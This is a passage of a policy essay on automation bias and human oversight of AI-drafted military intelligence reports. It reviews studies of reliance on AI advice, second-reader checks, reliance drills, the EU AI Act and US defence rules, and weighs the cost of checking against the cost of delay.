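Labelling machine-written passages would address a failure in the Chinese ship case, where officers received a report without knowing that a chatbot had produced its main claim. However, knowing that advice came from AI doesn't necessarily make people more careful with it. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice that appeared to come from either an AI or a person. The radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. In a financial game, the 319 players relied more on advice labelled as coming from an AI, even when it contradicted other information they had.

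Neither experiment marked individual passages within a report. As more offices use AI for drafting, such marks may also appear on nearly everything, and readers may stop noticing them. Giving the manifest number and the name of the person who read it, as suggested earlier for the ship report, would be more useful but takes more work than an automatic label, because somebody has to open the manifest.

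### A second reader with the sources

A second reader can catch errors the author missed, but only by looking at the evidence. Someone given the ship report without the manifest could have corrected little except the writing.

Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning people that the AI could be wrong led them to check more, but emphasising their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti conclude that there is a lack of evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, so adding a signature line to a report probably won't improve checking much.

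The second reader should read the sources before the draft. This avoids anchoring and helps the reader notice omissions. In a set of visual search experiments, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm it had raised.

If a headquarters handles 300 reports a day and each second reading takes 20 minutes, second readings would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Few offices have enough analysts to do that for every report, but they could still require a second reading before deploying armed personnel on the basis of a report.

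### Training and drills

Training in the subject seems to protect people from bad AI advice. Romeo and Conti report that among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept an AI's wrong recommendations. In a smaller study, giving 40 students background knowledge about lending made them rely less on wrong predictions about loans.

The evidence for training in AI is less clear. The Pakistani physicians described earlier did worse with faulty advice despite a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't show whether the course had helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that AI assistance may help doctors more when they receive such training.

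Trainees' first impressions of a system also affect how much they rely on it. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A course made up of spectacular failures could therefore teach officers to reject good advice, so it would be better to show successes and failures in realistic proportions.

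The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. An intelligence office could plant an error in a draft, see who notices, and withdraw the draft before anyone acts on it. It should also plant some correct but surprising answers to see whether staff reject them. The report warns that people often delegate work to AI because it's convenient, so measures that make them work without it go against their incentives. Drills partly avoid this problem because staff can keep using the tool.

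### What a human in the loop needs

Governments often promise to keep "a human in the loop", usually meaning that a person must approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that a source familiar with current military policy told Lillis and Cohen there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. The person can prevent a mistake only if they have the right knowledge, enough time and the authority to refuse.

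*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, uses three cases to show how keeping a human in the loop can fail. The first is Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and brake but needs the driver to keep watching the road. Some drivers overestimated what the system could do, misunderstood their own role and stopped watching.

Airbus generally designs its software to keep pilots within set limits, while Boeing has traditionally given the pilot final authority. Either approach can work if pilots understand it. But on the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots on the first flight had formal authority over the aircraft, but Boeing hadn't told them about the software they were trying to counteract.

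The third case compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. The Army normally left more to automation, while the Navy kept its crews in closer control. An organisation's habits can therefore affect the outcome as much as the technology does. Closer control has its own risks. The Aegis crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, acted on a mistaken human judgement.

Time is the hardest requirement to meet in a fast campaign. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. A single officer reviewing all of them around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a recommendation but not to investigate a building. In a study of 40 people that Romeo and Conti review, giving people less time to decide after they saw the AI's suggestion made them rely on it more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study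 of pathologists, found no increase in the frequency of automation bias under time pressure, though the resulting errors seemed to become more severe. Automation bias occurred in only about 7 percent of cases, so the study could easily have missed a change in frequency.

The reviewer must also be allowed to stop the action, ask for new evidence or answer "not known". If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification, the procedure favours approval. An office can check its records for signs of this bias. If a tool is wrong in about 5 percent of cases and a reviewer has approved all 1,000 of its recommendations, the reviewer has almost certainly approved dozens of mistakes.

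### The rules in late 2026

Several laws and policies deal with human oversight, but few apply to an AI-written intelligence report:

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires | Does it cover a report like the one about the ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but not yet in application | People overseeing high-risk systems must be able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them | No. The Act excludes military and national-security systems |
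| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | None; it is a political commitment | States should train users to understand a system's limits and reduce automation bias | Yes, since it includes decision support and intelligence |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding within the Pentagon | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No. It governs weapons |

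Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even a civilian ministry's tool for drafting options papers might not count as high-risk, because that use isn't on the Act's list.

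Article 14 is still a useful checklist for an armed force. Its weakest point is that it relies on awareness, since people who know about automation bias can still show it. The Political Declaration covers more of the relevant systems but has no means of enforcement. Directive 3000.09 requires careful testing and training for weapons, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it doesn't cover a false report that leads a commander to use an ordinary weapon.

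The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly about adoption. Its memo calls for putting leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every classification level, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. It also aims to make new models available within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to thoroughly revalidate AI systems with each new model.

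### Whether the United States has a single standard

Several US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that no single set of standards governs how to verify information from AI. The public rules are consistent with their account. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, while the Pentagon's testing guidance and the framework Congress ordered in Section 1533 are for assessing systems, not for checking an individual report before someone acts on it.

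Analysts still have to check their work. Directive 203 requires them to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty, and Directive 206 requires source references in finished analysis. Both apply regardless of who or what drafted the product. But they were written for the intelligence agencies before chatbots existed, and they don't explain how to check a chatbot's claim. Special Operations Command isn't one of the 18 members of the US intelligence community, and the published accounts don't identify which standard its analyst was following. Individual commands may have classified or internal rules. The officials are therefore right that there is no common standard for AI, but it doesn't follow that no standards applied.

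Government systems don't fill this gap. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff" with cosmetic changes.

### The dispute over speed

People who fear delay most point out that people also die because of delays. A warning that arrives after the missile is useless, and reports about AI failures rarely include the deaths that a timely warning would have prevented. Human staffs are also slow and make mistakes. Long approval processes can leave soldiers with an outdated model while an enemy uses a newer one. Wide access lets the people who know each job discover what the tools are good for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced the January strategy, and the strategy memo treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

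People who fear error most reply that speed can remove the chance to correct a mistake. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". If a false report leads to a battle with a nuclear-armed country, correcting the report the next day won't undo the battle. An enemy who knows that a force acts on AI output within minutes can also feed that force false signals. AI also saves time that staff can spend on checking. If a draft that took 20 minutes now takes two, staff can check it for ten minutes and still finish sooner than before.

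The first group can answer that the old process is the wrong comparison, because the enemy is getting faster too. This is a good argument when the two sides are racing to act first, but many decisions aren't races.

Both groups could accept the same rule for when to check. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *r* the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, *H* the harm from acting on a wrong one and *D* the harm from the delay. Ignoring sound outputs that the check wrongly rejects, it is worthwhile when:

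*e* × *r* × *H* > *D*

If a system is wrong 5 percent of the time and a check catches 80 percent of its errors, the check is worth the delay only when acting on a wrong output is more than 25 times as harmful as the delay. A crew with seconds to respond to an incoming missile may not meet that condition, so its checks have to happen beforehand, in testing and training. A check is easier to justify before boarding a cargo ship, because a navy can follow the ship while someone reads the manifest, and boarding it by mistake could start a war.
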